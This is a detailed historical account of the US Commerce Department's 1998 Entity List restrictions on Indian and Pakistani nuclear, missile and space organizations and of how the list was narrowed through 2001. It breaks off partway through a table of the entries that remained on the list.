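# US blacklisting of Indian and Pakistani nuclear, missile and space organizations after the 1998 tests

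## The 1998 tests and the US Entity List before them

In May 1998 India and then Pakistan tested nuclear explosives. The United States cut off most aid, arms sales and government credit to both countries; the president had almost no choice under American law. That November the Commerce Department went further than the law required and added many Indian and Pakistani laboratories, factories, government agencies and private firms to its Entity List. This is a published list of foreign organizations to which American companies need a license to ship goods, even goods that often need no license for other buyers. In a 1999 act quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Sanctions*, Congress put the number of names at nearly 300 and asked for a narrower list. The United States has since removed India's organizations in stages, but it has kept Pakistan's on the list and added more.

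The Entity List was fifteen months old when India tested, and the laboratories at the center of both weapons programs were already on it.

### The tests and the organizations behind them

India had exploded one nuclear device before 1998, in May 1974. On 11 May 1998 its government announced three underground tests at Pokharan, in the western desert near the Pakistani border, and on 13 May it announced two more. The tests surprised the US government. A month earlier, Indian leaders had reportedly assured American visitors that no change in nuclear policy was imminent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *India-Pakistan Nuclear Tests and U.S. Response*. President Clinton sent Deputy Secretary of State Strobe Talbott to dissuade Pakistan from testing in response, but Pakistan announced five tests on 28 May and a sixth on 30 May.

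The size and number of the explosions are disputed. Indian scientists claimed about 43 kilotons (thousands of tons of TNT) for the largest device of 11 May, which they described as a thermonuclear, or hydrogen, bomb, in which a fission explosion sets off fusion. They claimed 12 kilotons for a plain fission device and less than one for each of the other three. The seismologist Terry Wallace estimated the yield on 11 May at 10 to 15 kilotons, and found no sign of more than one explosion that day and no trace of any on 13 May. Pakistani scientists' claims for 28 May ranged from 30 to 45 kilotons, while Wallace estimated 9 to 12.

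These doubts matter for trade in computers, the first items the Entity List covered. A government unsure of its designs has reason to keep working on them, and if it has also given up further tests, as India did within days, it will do much of that work on computers. The Congressional Research Service thought the two small explosions of 13 May were probably useful mainly as data for future simulations.

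India's Department of Atomic Energy (DAE) oversees both power reactors and weapons work. Its main laboratory, the Bhabha Atomic Research Center (BARC) at Trombay in Mumbai, designed the nuclear devices. The Defense Research and Development Organization (DRDO), an arm of the defense ministry, worked with the DAE on the weapons and develops the missiles to carry them, including the Agni, with a planned range of 2,500 km. The DAE and DRDO published the yields of the Indian tests in a joint statement on 17 May. The Indian Space Research Organization (ISRO) is a civilian agency that builds satellites and the rockets to launch them. It is relevant here because satellite launchers and long-range missiles need much of the same propulsion and guidance technology, so a part sold for one can end up in the other.

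Pakistan's counterpart to the DAE is the Pakistan Atomic Energy Commission (PAEC), whose scientist Samar Mubarakmand led the Pakistani tests. Khan Research Laboratories (KRL) at Kahuta, under Abdul Qadeer Khan, enriched uranium for the bombs and also worked on missiles. The National Development Complex worked on missiles too, and the United States later put it under separate missile sanctions.

India's and Pakistan's nuclear weapons programs were already old by 1998. The Congressional Research Service judges that Pakistan probably became able to build a bomb at some point in the 1980s. By late 1995, Pakistan's leaders knew that India's scientists could test soon after getting political approval. Much of Pakistan's help had come from China, and US export licensing could not have stopped it. According to one press account the Service cites, China supplied blueprints, highly enriched uranium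 and tritium for a design that Chinese scientists had tested in 1966.

### Items, buyers and the catch-all

The United States controls exports of civilian and "dual-use" products (those with both civilian and military uses) through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The Commerce Department's Bureau of Export Administration (BXA), renamed the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) in April 2002, runs them. The regulations cover goods, software and technology, and they still apply after an American item leaves the country. For example, a German firm that resells an American machine tool to India is making a "reexport" and may need an American license.

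Whether a shipment needs a license depends first on the item. The Commerce Control List (CCL) describes sensitive items by their technical characteristics and gives one or more reasons for controlling each. The reasons that matter most here are nuclear nonproliferation (NP) and missile technology (MT). Items that are subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) but not on the CCL are designated EAR99. *"Catch All" Controls* (Nilsson 2000), a speech by a Commerce official, put EAR99 items at more than 95 percent of American exports. A restriction on CCL items therefore leaves most trade unaffected, while one on "all items subject to the EAR" covers even office furniture.

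A license requirement is also not a ban. Officials judge applications under one of several stated review policies. Under a policy of denial, they refuse. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse unless the applicant shows good reason for an exception. They may instead review applications case by case or start from a presumption of approval. License applications for exports to two organizations on the Entity List can therefore have quite different chances of approval.

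Export controls on listed items miss the ordinary goods that a weapons laboratory also buys. During the Iran-Iraq war, an American company nearly shipped Iraq a sophisticated furnace that could have been used in weapons work. Odessey (1997) reported for the US Information Agency, in *Commerce Department Names Names of Weapons Proliferators*, that no regulation covered the furnace but Commerce officials stopped the sale anyway. President George H. W. Bush responded with the Enhanced Proliferation Control Initiative of 1991, a "catch-all" control. It requires exporters to seek a license for any item under the regulations, including EAR99 items, if they know or have reason to know that it will be used in nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or in missiles.

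Such controls began earlier for nuclear uses; Nilsson dates the first to the early 1980s. According to the Department of Commerce's *Nuclear Non-Proliferation*, the nuclear control covered work on bombs and also work at reactors and fuel plants outside safeguards, the inspections and accounting that the International Atomic Energy Agency uses to verify that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. It applied to some plants, such as those that separate isotopes or reprocess spent fuel, even when they were under safeguards.

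A catch-all control leaves the seller to work out who the buyer is. Commerce published warning signs, such as a small bakery ordering a high-performance computer, but few weapons laboratories are that easy to identify, so exporters wanted the government to name them.

### The first names, 1997

The government took six years to publish the name of a foreign organization. Eileen Albanese, director of the Commerce office that dealt with exporters, told Odessey that intelligence agencies feared exposing their sources and the State Department feared harming relations with the countries concerned. In December 1996 the National Security Council imposed a timetable. When an exporter asked about a foreign organization, Commerce would gather information for two or three weeks. Five agencies (Commerce, Defense, Energy, State and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency) then had 14 days to decide by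 majority vote whether to publish the name, and an outvoted agency could appeal to higher officials.

The Entity List began on 3 February 1997 with one entry. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Entity List* (1997) required American firms to get a license to ship Ben-Gurion University in Israel computers rated between 2,000 and 7,000 Mtops (millions of theoretical operations per second, the measure of computing speed then in use). On 16 May the bureau's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1997) added Bharat Electronics, an Indian company, and required a license for all items subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The agencies had disagreed about listing the company, and the decision went up to higher officials, who let it stand. On 1 October the bureau narrowed the entry to the company's sites in Bangalore and Hyderabad and dropped the license requirement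 for EAR99 goods, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Rules Affecting the EAR*, an official index.

On 30 June, a further *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1997) added the nuclear laboratories: BARC and the Indira Gandhi Center for Atomic Research (IGCAR) in India, and KRL and the Pakistan Institute for Nuclear Science and Technology, including its New Labs at Rawalpindi, in Pakistan. A second rule that day added the company Indian Rare Earths and Pakistan's National Development Centre, an earlier rendering of the National Development Complex's name. Exporting any item subject to the EAR to any of the six now required a license.

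Events in South Asia do not seem to have determined when the rules were published. The same rules named Russian, Chinese and Israeli nuclear laboratories, and RFE/RL's *Russia* (1997) traced their publication to a sale in which the American firm Silicon Graphics supplied two supercomputers to Chelyabinsk-70, a Russian weapons laboratory. The company said it had not known what the institute was. *Sites in 5 Countries Identified with Weapons Proliferation* (Odessey, 1997) reports that the laboratory had boasted of its purchase early in 1997 and that members of Congress pressed the administration for names.

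American officials had modest aims for the list. Under Secretary of Commerce William Reinsch presented it in the Bureau of Export Administration's *BXA Facts Entities* (1997) as an incomplete notice to exporters. Albanese hoped the threat of bad publicity would lead organizations to give up weapons work, and she said that those that did could come off the list. Gary Milhollin, director of the Wisconsin Project, which monitors proliferation, called the list "incredibly small". He had a point about South Asia, since the list included only four Indian and three Pakistani names by the end of 1997, and neither DRDO nor ISRO was among them.

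India tested 315 days after BARC was added to the list. Listing the core laboratories did not prevent the tests, but this is weak evidence of what a listing can do. India had come close to testing in late 1995 and pulled back after American diplomats intervened, and Pakistan's design was older still. A license requirement on new American goods could hardly affect a bomb that already existed. The listing also carried no threat tied to testing, because BARC was already on the list and might have expected to stay there whether or not India tested.

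The United States had put the bomb laboratories BARC and KRL on the Entity List before the 1998 tests, and already required a license to export any item to them. In November 1998, it adopted a presumption of denial for those license applications and added DRDO and ISRO to the list.

### What the law required and what Commerce added

A different law, the Glenn Amendment, did tie sanctions to testing. Congress adopted it in 1977, three years after India's first test, according to the Arms Control Association's *Confrontation and Retreat* (2000), and in 1994 reenacted it as section 102(b) of the Arms Export Control Act. It requires the president to impose sanctions once he determines that a "non-nuclear-weapon state" has detonated a nuclear explosive device.

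The law defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, the cutoff in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. India's 1974 test came after that date, so India legally remained a non-nuclear-weapon state no matter how many bombs it built. A nuclear explosive device is defined as anything designed to release, in an instant, more nuclear energy than a pound of TNT would. Seismologists' dispute over the yields of the tests therefore made no legal difference, since even a bomb that fizzled would have counted.

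As the law stood in May 1998, according to the text in the Congressional Research Service study, the United States government had to:

- (A) end assistance under the Foreign Assistance Act, except humanitarian aid and food;
- (B) end sales of defense articles and services, and licenses to export anything on the US Munitions List;
- (C) end military financing;
- (D) refuse credit, guarantees and other financial assistance from any US agency, with exceptions for humanitarian assistance and certain intelligence matters;
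- (E) oppose loans and technical assistance from international financial institutions, such as the World Bank;
- (F) forbid American banks to lend to the country's government, except for purchases of food and farm goods;
- (G) prohibit exports of "specific goods and technology", food and farm goods excepted, under the powers of the Export Administration Act.

Clinton made the determination on India on 13 May, in his *Memorandum on Sanctions Against India for Detonation of a Nuclear Device* (1998), and an identical one on Pakistan on 30 May, in the White House's *Sanctions Against Pakistan for Detonation of a Nuclear Explosive Device* (1998). The law allowed him to wait for up to 30 days of congressional session in each case, but he did not. No president had used section 102(b) before, and the agencies had no regulations for carrying it out. The law also had no procedure for ending the sanctions,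 so relief had to come from Congress, which began to grant it that July.

Much of this repeated earlier restrictions on Pakistan. In 1979 President Carter had found it in violation of an earlier law, the Symington Amendment, because it was secretly building a uranium enrichment plant. Between 1982 and 1990 Pakistan received American aid only under presidential waivers, and by 1998 another law, the Pressler Amendment, barred most military aid and equipment.

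Of the seven sanctions, only (G) called on the Commerce Department to restrict dual-use exports. In it, Congress required a prohibition on specific goods without naming any. Commerce's Bureau of Export Administration issued interim guidance to exporters on 28 May and 3 June and announced a fuller policy on 22 June. *India and Pakistan Sanctions and Other Measures* (1998) added that policy to the regulations on 19 November.

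In that document, the bureau itself distinguished what the law required from what it chose to add. To carry out (G), it adopted a policy of denial for NP and MT items to every buyer in India and Pakistan, with a few exceptions, chiefly for computers and the safety of civil aircraft. It described the additions to the Entity List as "discretionary measures" that would supplement the sanctions. Under the policy of denial, an Indian textile mill with no link to any weapon could not buy an NP-controlled machine tool. A laboratory on the Entity List needed a license for the whole range of American goods, or, if it was a military body, for those on the CCL. The law required some version of the policy of denial and Commerce picked the items, but no provision of the Glenn Amendment required the additions to the Entity List.

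Because the listings rested on Commerce's general authority over exports, officials could add or remove names by publishing a new rule, without an act of Congress. When President George W. Bush waived the last of the Glenn sanctions in September 2001, the organizations on the Entity List therefore did not automatically come off it.

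## What the November 1998 rule prohibited

The Bureau of Export Administration's rule on India and Pakistan took effect on 19 November 1998, the day it was published. Exporters could comment only afterwards, until 19 January, because US law lets agencies skip advance notice for regulations involving military or foreign affairs. Once the rule took effect, a company with an order from either country had to check the item against a country-wide policy of denial and the buyer against the Entity List. The older catch-all control could still block a sale that passed both checks.

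### Items denied to every buyer

The Commerce Department first restricted exports to government buyers. Because of the risk of diversion, the Bureau of Export Administration's *Interim Guidance on Indian And Pakistan Export Control Licensing Policy* (1998), dated 29 May, suspended existing licenses for nuclear nonproliferation (NP) and missile technology (MT) items going to the two governments and to state-affiliated firms involved in proliferation. The bureau also refused pending applications for such sales. Private buyers could still receive goods under licenses already issued. In June the bureau extended the refusals to every buyer, and the November rule kept them.

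The country-wide policy was crude, but unlike a list of names, it dealt with diversion by keeping unlisted firms from receiving items they could pass on to a weapons laboratory.

The bureau made an exception for aircraft safety. Some MT items, such as gyroscopes and accelerometers, are also standard equipment on airliners. Exporters could still ship some of these for civil aviation safety under a License Exception, which let them ship without applying for a license. Officials would review applications for other aircraft safety exports case by case.

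A separate policy covered computers. The bureau rated their speed in MTOPS, which is calculated from a machine's design, including the number of processors and their maximum speeds, rather than measured on a real task. For computers above 2,000 MTOPS, the rule set a presumption of denial if the buyer was on the Entity List. Officials judged applications for unlisted buyers case by case, so an ordinary Indian university might get a fast American computer, but it could not get an NP-controlled instrument.

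Computers slower than the 2,000 figure also faced a presumption of denial when sold to listed organizations, according to the Bureau of Export Administration's *India/Pakistan Inquiries* (1998), a set of answers to exporters dated 4 December.

### Three classes of listed organization

Each new Indian or Pakistani entry on the Entity List referred to one of three sets of conditions. The first set applied to government bodies that the agencies had determined to be involved in nuclear or missile work, the second to "parastatal" (state-affiliated) and private firms involved in such work, and the third to military bodies. The table is based on the rule's text and the Bureau of Export Administration's own summary of it, *Dual-use Export Control Sanctions India and Pakistan* (1998).

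| Class and examples | Items that needed a license | Applications for NP and MT items | Applications for other items | What was exempt or easier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government bodies in nuclear or missile work (BARC, DRDO, ISRO, KRL) | All items subject to the EAR, including EAR99 | Denial; for computers, presumption of denial | Presumption of denial | Civil aircraft safety: some License Exceptions, otherwise case by case |
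| State-affiliated and private firms in nuclear or missile work (Bharat Heavy Electricals, Pakistani trading companies) | All items subject to the EAR, including EAR99 | Denial; for computers, presumption of denial | Presumption of denial | Civil aircraft safety, as above; non-weapons trade under an existing business arrangement: presumption of approval, except for NP and MT items |
| Military bodies (Indian ordnance factories, Karachi naval base) | Items on the CCL only | Denial; for computers, presumption of denial | Presumption of denial | EAR99 items: no license needed; civil aircraft safety, as above |

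The rule restricted military bodies least because its main target was nuclear and missile work. In its press release on the list, the Commerce Department said the policy was meant to deter proliferation while minimizing economic harm to the people of the two countries. Denying ordinary goods, such as office chairs, to a factory that made army uniforms would have done little to deter proliferation.

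An exporter could not tell an organization's class from its name. DRDO's Defence Food Research Laboratory in Mysore was in the nuclear and missile class, so an exporter needed a license to send it even American stationery. The listing of the Ordnance Clothing Factory at Avadi imposed no such requirement. The rule put Pakistan's Gadwal Uranium Enrichment Plant in the military class despite its nuclear work, so its listing did not impose a license requirement on EAR99 goods. The catch-all control still applied there, and a seller could hardly claim not to know that the plant enriched uranium.

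The Bureau of Export Administration confused the classes in one entry. It gave Pakistan's Wah Munitions Plant the license requirement for military bodies but the review policy for government nuclear and missile bodies. The bureau corrected the entry eight days later in *Correction to: India and Pakistan Sanctions and Other Measures* (1998).

### Subordinate entities and the catch-all

DAE, DRDO and ISRO each had many laboratories and plants, and the rule covered only the subordinate entities it named. The entry for the DAE covered its offices in Mumbai "and subordinate entities specifically listed in this Supplement". The rule also listed only parts of some companies. The entry for Bharat Heavy Electricals, a state-owned maker of power-plant equipment, named sites in Trichy, Hyderabad, Hardwar, New Delhi and Ranipet, but not its large works at Bhopal. The rule named only the Hazira works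 of the engineering firm Larsen & Toubro and only two divisions of the manufacturer Godrej & Boyce. At the Indian Institute of Technology in Mumbai, it named the physics and aerospace engineering departments and a space technology unit, so the chemistry department could buy ordinary American goods without a license.

A unit that the rule did not name was still subject to the catch-all, which the regulations call General Prohibition Five. It covers nuclear propulsion at sea as well as weapons work, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Control Policy*. For missiles, the Code's *Restrictions on certain missile end-uses* require a license if the exporter knows that the item is going to a named project. The named Indian projects included the Agni and Prithvi missiles and satellite launchers such as the Polar Satellite Launch Vehicle.

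Exporters needed a license for a sale to a named unit, whatever they knew about how the goods would be used. For a sale to an unnamed unit, they had to consider where the goods would end up. The bureau told exporters to treat its listing of an organization as a "red flag", and an order from a sister laboratory of a listed one would give a careful company reason to ask questions.

A listed organization, such as ISRO's headquarters, might order and pay for equipment that the American seller shipped directly to an unlisted institute. According to the Bureau of Export Administration, the seller needed a license if the listed organization took possession of the goods at any point or was their final recipient or user. If the organization only placed the order, its listing did not require a license.

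### Old contracts and goods already on the way

The rule was most generous to American companies that already did business with the listed firms. If an item was not controlled for nuclear nonproliferation (NP) or missile technology (MT) reasons, officials would consider the application case by case. They would presume approval if neither the business arrangement nor the sale involved nuclear or missile activities.

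The bureau defined "business arrangement" broadly to include general contracts, agreements under which the buyer sends purchase orders over time, and offset agreements, in which a seller promises some return business to the buyer's country. A long history of supplying an item could qualify even without a current contract. The exporter had to send proof with the application, and the bureau decided with other agencies whether the arrangement counted. The bureau estimated, as federal rules require, that attaching these documents would take ten minutes, on top of about 40 for the license form.

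The 2,000-MTOPS computer speed threshold probably mattered most to a listed firm when it had an existing arrangement. In its December answers, the bureau offered a presumption of approval for slower computers once it had confirmed such an arrangement. For faster computers, the rule applied a presumption of denial to all applications from listed organizations and mentioned no exception for existing customers.

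The rule had no comparable provision for government laboratories, so an American company that had supplied BARC for years was treated the same as one that had never sold it anything. Companies also could not use a Special Comprehensive License, an authorization covering many shipments, to send goods to anyone on the list.

The listings also affected the servicing of equipment delivered long before the rule. An American technician needed a license to install or repair a machine at a listed laboratory if the job involved supplying parts, software or technology subject to the EAR. The bureau said the same applied to warranty work, so a company could be contractually obliged to repair a machine but not be permitted to send the part.

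The bureau allowed a four-week grace period for goods in transit. Shipments that had not previously needed an individual license could continue if they were already on their way to an American port on 19 November to fill an actual order, and if they left the country by midnight on 17 December. Exporters asked whether the rule's phrase "on dock for loading" covered their own loading docks. It did not, because the goods had to have left the company's premises. Companies could not extend the deadline by moving goods into a bonded warehouse, which is still inside the United States for export purposes. Software and technical data sent electronically had to be out of the exporter's control by midnight on 19 November.

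### Five shipments

An ordinary office printer is an EAR99 item, which a company could have sold to most Indian buyers without a license. Selling one to BARC required a license because BARC was in the class of government bodies for which every American item needed one. Officials would start from a presumption of denial, and the printer's harmlessness did not qualify it for an exception. In March 2000 the Bureau of Export Administration switched to a presumption of approval for EAR99 items going to this class and to the listed firms, but it still required a license.

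The country-wide policy for NP-controlled items depended only on the item, so the Entity List did not change the outcome for these items. For example, some fast oscilloscopes, which record very brief electrical signals, are NP-controlled because they are also useful in nuclear weapons work. If the physics department of an unlisted university that teaches undergraduates wanted one, officials would refuse the application, and BARC could expect the same answer.

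The Field Gun Factory at Kanpur, which makes artillery, could buy American office furniture, an EAR99 item, without a license unless the catch-all applied. The bureau confirmed that military bodies could also buy computers classified as EAR99 under the same condition. Selling the same furniture to Pakistan Ordnance Factories required a license, which the seller would probably not get, because the bureau had put that organization in the government nuclear and missile class.

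For example, an American firm might have supplied Bharat Heavy Electricals' Hyderabad plant for ten years with electronic equipment that is on the CCL for reasons other than NP or MT. The firm would have to apply for a license and attach proof of the arrangement. Officials should presume approval if the equipment is for a coal-fired power station, but they would review the application case by case, without that presumption, if it is for a nuclear one. They would refuse a license for an NP-controlled version of the equipment despite the ten years of trade. If the customer were the company's Bhopal works, which was not listed, the firm would need only whatever license the item normally required for India.

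The 1998 list named the centers where ISRO designed rockets, made propellant and launched vehicles, but not the ISRO Satellite Centre in Bangalore, which built the satellites. An American company could send the Satellite Centre ordinary test equipment, classified as EAR99, without a license, as long as it did not know that the equipment was for a launch vehicle. But equipment that passed through the stores at ISRO's headquarters, also in Bangalore, would need a license because the headquarters was on the list.

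The last example shows how much the rule required of exporters. Two buildings of the same agency in the same city had different legal statuses, so the seller had to know which one would receive the shipment.

### Outside the rule's reach

The rule also covered reexports, so a dealer in Singapore reselling an American printer to BARC needed the same license as a company in Ohio exporting one. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Items subject to the EAR* (2001) also includes certain foreign goods made directly with American technology.

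For India and Pakistan, the rule covered a foreign product with American parts only if "controlled" American content made up more than 25 percent of its value. Suppose a German company sells a machine for $400,000. If the machine contains $80,000 of controlled American parts, the share is 20 percent and the company needs no American license. If it contains $120,000, the share is 30 percent and the sale counts as a reexport. The threshold did not apply to the fastest computers. In the 2001 edition, a foreign computer above 28,000 MTOPS that contained certain American chips needed an American license, however small the chips' share of its value.

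The method for counting American parts narrowed the rule's reach further. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (*15 C.F.R. Supplement No. 2 to Part 734*), the manufacturer leaves out parts that could go to the destination country without a license. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *De minimis Rules Guidelines*, a later guide, likewise puts no limit on EAR99 parts except for a few sanctioned countries. Because the test depends on the destination country, ordinary American components in a Japanese printer would seem not to count even when the buyer was BARC, so the laboratory could get a Japanese printer even though it could not easily get an American one.

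Listed organizations could receive goods made in India or Pakistan, but an American company needed a license to send those organizations parts or manufacturing technology. The regulations did not cover published information or the results of basic research. According to the Bureau of Export Administration, Americans could invest in a listed organization unless they knew that their activities would directly assist weapons work. The sanctions law exempted food and farm goods, including fertilizer, but the November text did not make clear that this exemption still applied, and in December the bureau promised a revision.

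The rule did not cover arms or reactor components because other agencies licensed them. The State Department handled arms, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission handled reactor components, and the Energy Department handled technology for producing nuclear materials.

Foreign suppliers were the largest gap in the rule. The Commerce Department's *India and Pakistan*, a chapter of a report to Congress on its export controls, acknowledged that no other country had imposed new dual-use controls after the tests. Many of the affected items were already under international nuclear and missile controls, so a German or Japanese firm might also need its own government's permission to sell them. But a "considerable number" of the other items were available from many foreign sources. The November rule could keep American versions of those items from a listed laboratory but could not stop it from buying foreign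 ones.

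## Who was put on the list, and how it was cut by 2001

The Commerce Department published the names on 13 November 1998, six days before the rule took effect. It said it was listing 40 Indian and 46 Pakistani organizations, along with a number of their subordinate entities. Reporters had to guess at the total. The Tribune's *USA blacklists 240 Indian units* (1998) put the subordinate entities at about 200 in India and 100 in Pakistan, which would make almost 390 names.

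The published list is shorter. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Supplement No. 4 to Part 744* (1998) has 304 rows, 212 for India and 92 for Pakistan. A few rows repeat an organization under another name (KRL has three), so the number of separate organizations is just under 300, the figure Congress later used.

### Choosing the names

Officials published little about how they chose the organizations. Roger Majak, the assistant secretary for export administration, said only that the department had thoroughly assessed the best available information on them and on the weapons programs. A task force from several agencies continued to review other organizations that the department might add.

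Under the rule, officials could list an agency or company if they determined that it was "involved in nuclear or missile activities", without having to show how much it contributed. Military bodies did not need that connection, because the Bureau of Export Administration added them to supplement the sanctions. A later Commerce Department report described the listed organizations as involved in nuclear, missile or conventional weapons work. The list gave no reasons for individual entries, so a listed laboratory could not learn what evidence officials had against it.

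Many entries were obvious choices. In India they included the Cirus and Dhruva reactors, the uranium enrichment plant at Trombay, DRDO's missile laboratories in Hyderabad and the Vikram Sarabhai Space Centre. In Pakistan they included the Khushab reactor, centrifuge plants at Golra and Sihala, and the rocket workshops of the national space agency, the Space and Upper Atmospheric Research Commission (SUPARCO).

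Other names had no obvious link to a bomb or a missile:

- DRDO's 39 listed subordinates included the Defence Food Research Laboratory and institutes for psychology, physiology, fire research and "workstudy".
- India's listed ordnance works included clothing factories at Avadi and Shahjahanpur, parachute factories at Kanpur and Chandigarh, and a staff college.
- The DAE's listed institutes included the Tata Institute of Fundamental Research in Mumbai, the Institute of Mathematical Sciences in Chennai and the Mehta Research Institute, which studied mathematics and mathematical physics.
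- Pakistan's military class included the Karachi naval base, five fertilizer plants, a soda ash works owned by ICI Pakistan and the Armed Forces Institute of Pathology.

Some Pakistani organizations may have been listed because of concern about chemical and biological weapons, although the rule did not give this as a ground for listing. The same class included two biotechnology institutes and a university laboratory that the bureau called the "Karachi CBW Research Institute". CBW usually stands for chemical and biological warfare.

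### The case for publishing and the objection

Majak argued that a published list would ease the burden on American exporters by clarifying their responsibilities. Under the catch-all control, companies had to identify weapons buyers themselves. An unnamed official told reporters that companies would now know which trade was prohibited and would not waste time on applications that the government would refuse. The department also hoped to avoid harming the public in India and Pakistan.

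The argument about clarity is sound, but it justifies publishing names more than it justifies the restrictions that came with them. The bureau predicted that the rule would increase license applications. Exporters were spared from investigating DRDO but had to apply for a license even to sell it a printer. The official also said the government had "no choice but to implement the law", although the bureau had classed the listings as discretionary.

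India's foreign ministry called the list "unfortunate" and part of a coercive approach. The Indian delegation raised the list with American officials in Rome the following week, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *Ongoing US Non-Proliferation Engagement With India and Pakistan* (1998).

India Environment Portal's *Counter Productive* (1999) raised scientists' objection that the sanctions covered every research institute funded by India's Department of Atomic Energy, including the Tata Institute and the Institute of Physics in Bhubaneswar. A letter warning of disastrous effects on science was already circulating in Indian universities and institutes. If they were right, officials had listed institutes because of their affiliation, without asking what each contributed to weapons.

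The Tribune noticed that almost all of India's defense installations were on the list. The compilers also seem to have misread some organization charts, since they put the Bhusawal Ordnance Factory under the Avadi Combine Engine Plant, which is in a different state, and a parachute factory under the Field Gun Factory.

But they left out ISRO's satellite center and the DAE's cancer hospital, the Tata Memorial Centre, and they listed only particular departments of technical universities and particular sites of some companies. The objection is strongest for DRDO, the ordnance factories and the DAE's research institutes.

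Listing a whole organization also makes it harder for a food laboratory to order an instrument and pass it to a missile laboratory in the same organization, although Commerce did not give this reason in its announcement. But the food laboratory then needs a license even for stationery, and the government apparently decided within about a year that the added control was not worth this burden.

### Congress sets a test

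In October 1999 Congress addressed the list in the defense appropriations act for fiscal year 2000. The act gave the president permanent authority to waive the Glenn sanctions. It also included a nonbinding "sense of Congress" that export controls should apply only to organizations making "direct and material contributions" to weapons of mass destruction and missile programs, and only to items that could contribute to such programs.

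By then, influential people in the United States increasingly thought the controls on India were far too broad and even counterproductive, according to *Limited Cooperation between Limited Allies* (Sahni, 2006).

The test covered both the organization and the goods sold to it. The Defence Food Research Laboratory would presumably not qualify for the list because it contributed nothing direct to a weapon. BARC would stay on the list, but a company could freely sell it office furniture, which does not help build a bomb.

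The Arms Control Association published a critical reading of the clause, saying it implicitly permitted exports that might indirectly help the weapons programs. This danger was limited at first because the government kept its country-wide policy of denying exports of items controlled for nuclear nonproliferation (NP) and missile technology (MT) reasons until October 2001.

### The removals of March 2000

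The administration responded quickly. In December 1999 the Commerce Department announced that it would remove 51 Indian organizations from the list, to focus the sanctions on those most directly involved in proliferation. It said the same items would stay restricted for the organizations that remained, and acknowledged that many of those items were routine.

The Bureau of Export Administration's *Export Administration Regulations Entity List* (2000) removed 51 organizations, effective 17 March 2000: 30 ordnance works and training schools, 14 DRDO units and seven DAE institutes. They included the food laboratory, the psychology institute, both clothing factories and the Tata Institute.

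No Indian company was removed from the list entirely, although Bharat Heavy Electricals had two of its five listed sites removed. The Defence Research and Development Organisation, the Department of Atomic Energy and the Department of Space also stayed on the list, which still had about 160 Indian entries in total.

Removal from the list changed more for the laboratories than for the ordnance factories. The factories had been in the military class, so they could already buy EAR99 goods without a license, while the 21 DRDO and DAE bodies had needed a license for everything. After removal, an American company could send the Tata Institute an ordinary printer as it would to any other Indian buyer, provided the company did not know of a prohibited use.

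The bureau did not explain its choices individually, and the reasons for some are hard to reconstruct. For example, it removed the Kanpur Small Arms Factory but kept the Ishapore Rifle Factory.

By March the bureau had also gone beyond the December announcement. It changed the review policy for EAR99 items from a presumption of denial to a presumption of approval for the government bodies and firms still on the list in both countries. It expected more applications, probably because companies now had some reason to apply. Items on the CCL still faced a presumption of denial, unless they fell under the exceptions for aircraft safety and existing business. The change only partly met the second part of Congress's test, because a company selling a printer to BARC would probably get a license but still had to apply for one.

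The same rule corrected two errors from 1998. It moved Pakistan's Gadwal Uranium Enrichment Plant from the military class to the government nuclear and missile class, so exporters now needed a license to send it even EAR99 goods. It also gave the Uranium Recovery Plant at Cochin, in India, a new class and a new parent organization. Four months later, on 26 July, a further *Export Administration Regulations Entity List* (2000) removed the Cochin plant and the Nuclear Science Centre in New Delhi from the list and added ISRO's tracking network.

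### Why no Pakistani organization was among the 51

Officials never explained why they left out Pakistan. In both December and March they described the decision as one about Indian organizations, although Congress's test applied to "Indian and Pakistani entities".

Pakistan's part of the list was shorter, but it also had many candidates for removal. A fertilizer plant and a pathology institute seem no more connected to nuclear weapons than an Indian gun factory, and the bureau removed them in October 2001.

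Politics in Washington is a more likely explanation. By mid-1999 the India caucus in the House of Representatives had 115 members, more than a quarter of the House, according to the Arms Control Association. Pakistan had no equivalent caucus, and the Pakistani-American population was about a tenth the size of the Indian-American one. American companies were also increasingly interested in the Indian market.

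However, this evidence is indirect, as none of it connects the caucus to the choice of the 51. The same Congress also helped Pakistan through the 1999 act, which let the president waive the older Symington and Pressler sanctions against it. In November 1998 Frank Pallone, the caucus's founder, had complained that Clinton's first relief package favored Pakistan, because the United States would support World Bank loans to Pakistan but not to India.

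The military coup in Pakistan may also have played a part. The army seized power on 12 October 1999, a day after House and Senate negotiators agreed on the bill. Both houses passed it within two days and barely discussed the coup. The administration announced the Indian removals about two months later. Doing the same for Pakistan's new military government might have been awkward then, though no official gave this as the reason.

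### The waiver and the rule of October 2001

In 2001 the Bush administration wanted to relax the sanctions on both countries at once. According to Wagner's *Bush Waives Nuclear-Related Sanctions on India, Pakistan*, officials had acknowledged for several weeks that the president was preparing to lift the sanctions on India, but they had not decided what to do about Pakistan. The attacks of 11 September decided the matter, because the United States needed Pakistan's help against terrorism. The State Department's spokesman said, "We intend to support those who support us."

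Bush signed the waiver on 22 September. In the White House's *Waiver of Nuclear-Related Sanctions on India and Pakistan* (2001), he certified that applying the sanctions on arms sales, military financing and dual-use exports "would not be in the national security interests of the United States". He waived the remaining sanctions under a separate provision. The document contains no finding that either country had restrained its nuclear program.

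The Bureau of Export Administration changed the Entity List in a separate rule, *India and Pakistan*, issued on 1 October. The bureau ended the country-wide policy of denial and returned to judging applications for NP and MT items case by case. It also abolished the three classes of listed organization. Exporters needed a license to send any American item to an organization still on the list, but officials would now consider CCL items case by case and presume approval for EAR99 items. This was a large change for BARC, which the government had previously refused almost all NP items as a matter of policy.

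The table shows what remained on the list.

| Type of organization | India (four headings) | Pakistan (20 entries) |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | DAE bodies: BARC; IGCAR; Indian Rare Earths; reactors, reprocessing and enrichment plants, heavy-water plants and the ammonia plants beside them | KRL; PAEC, including the National Development Complex, the Pakistan Institute for Nuclear Science and Technology, and reactors, reprocessing, uranium and heavy-water plants |
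| Defense research | DRDO units: Armament Research and Development Establishment; Defense Research and Development Lab; Missile Research and Development Complex; Solid State Physics Laboratory | Defence Science and Technology Organization |
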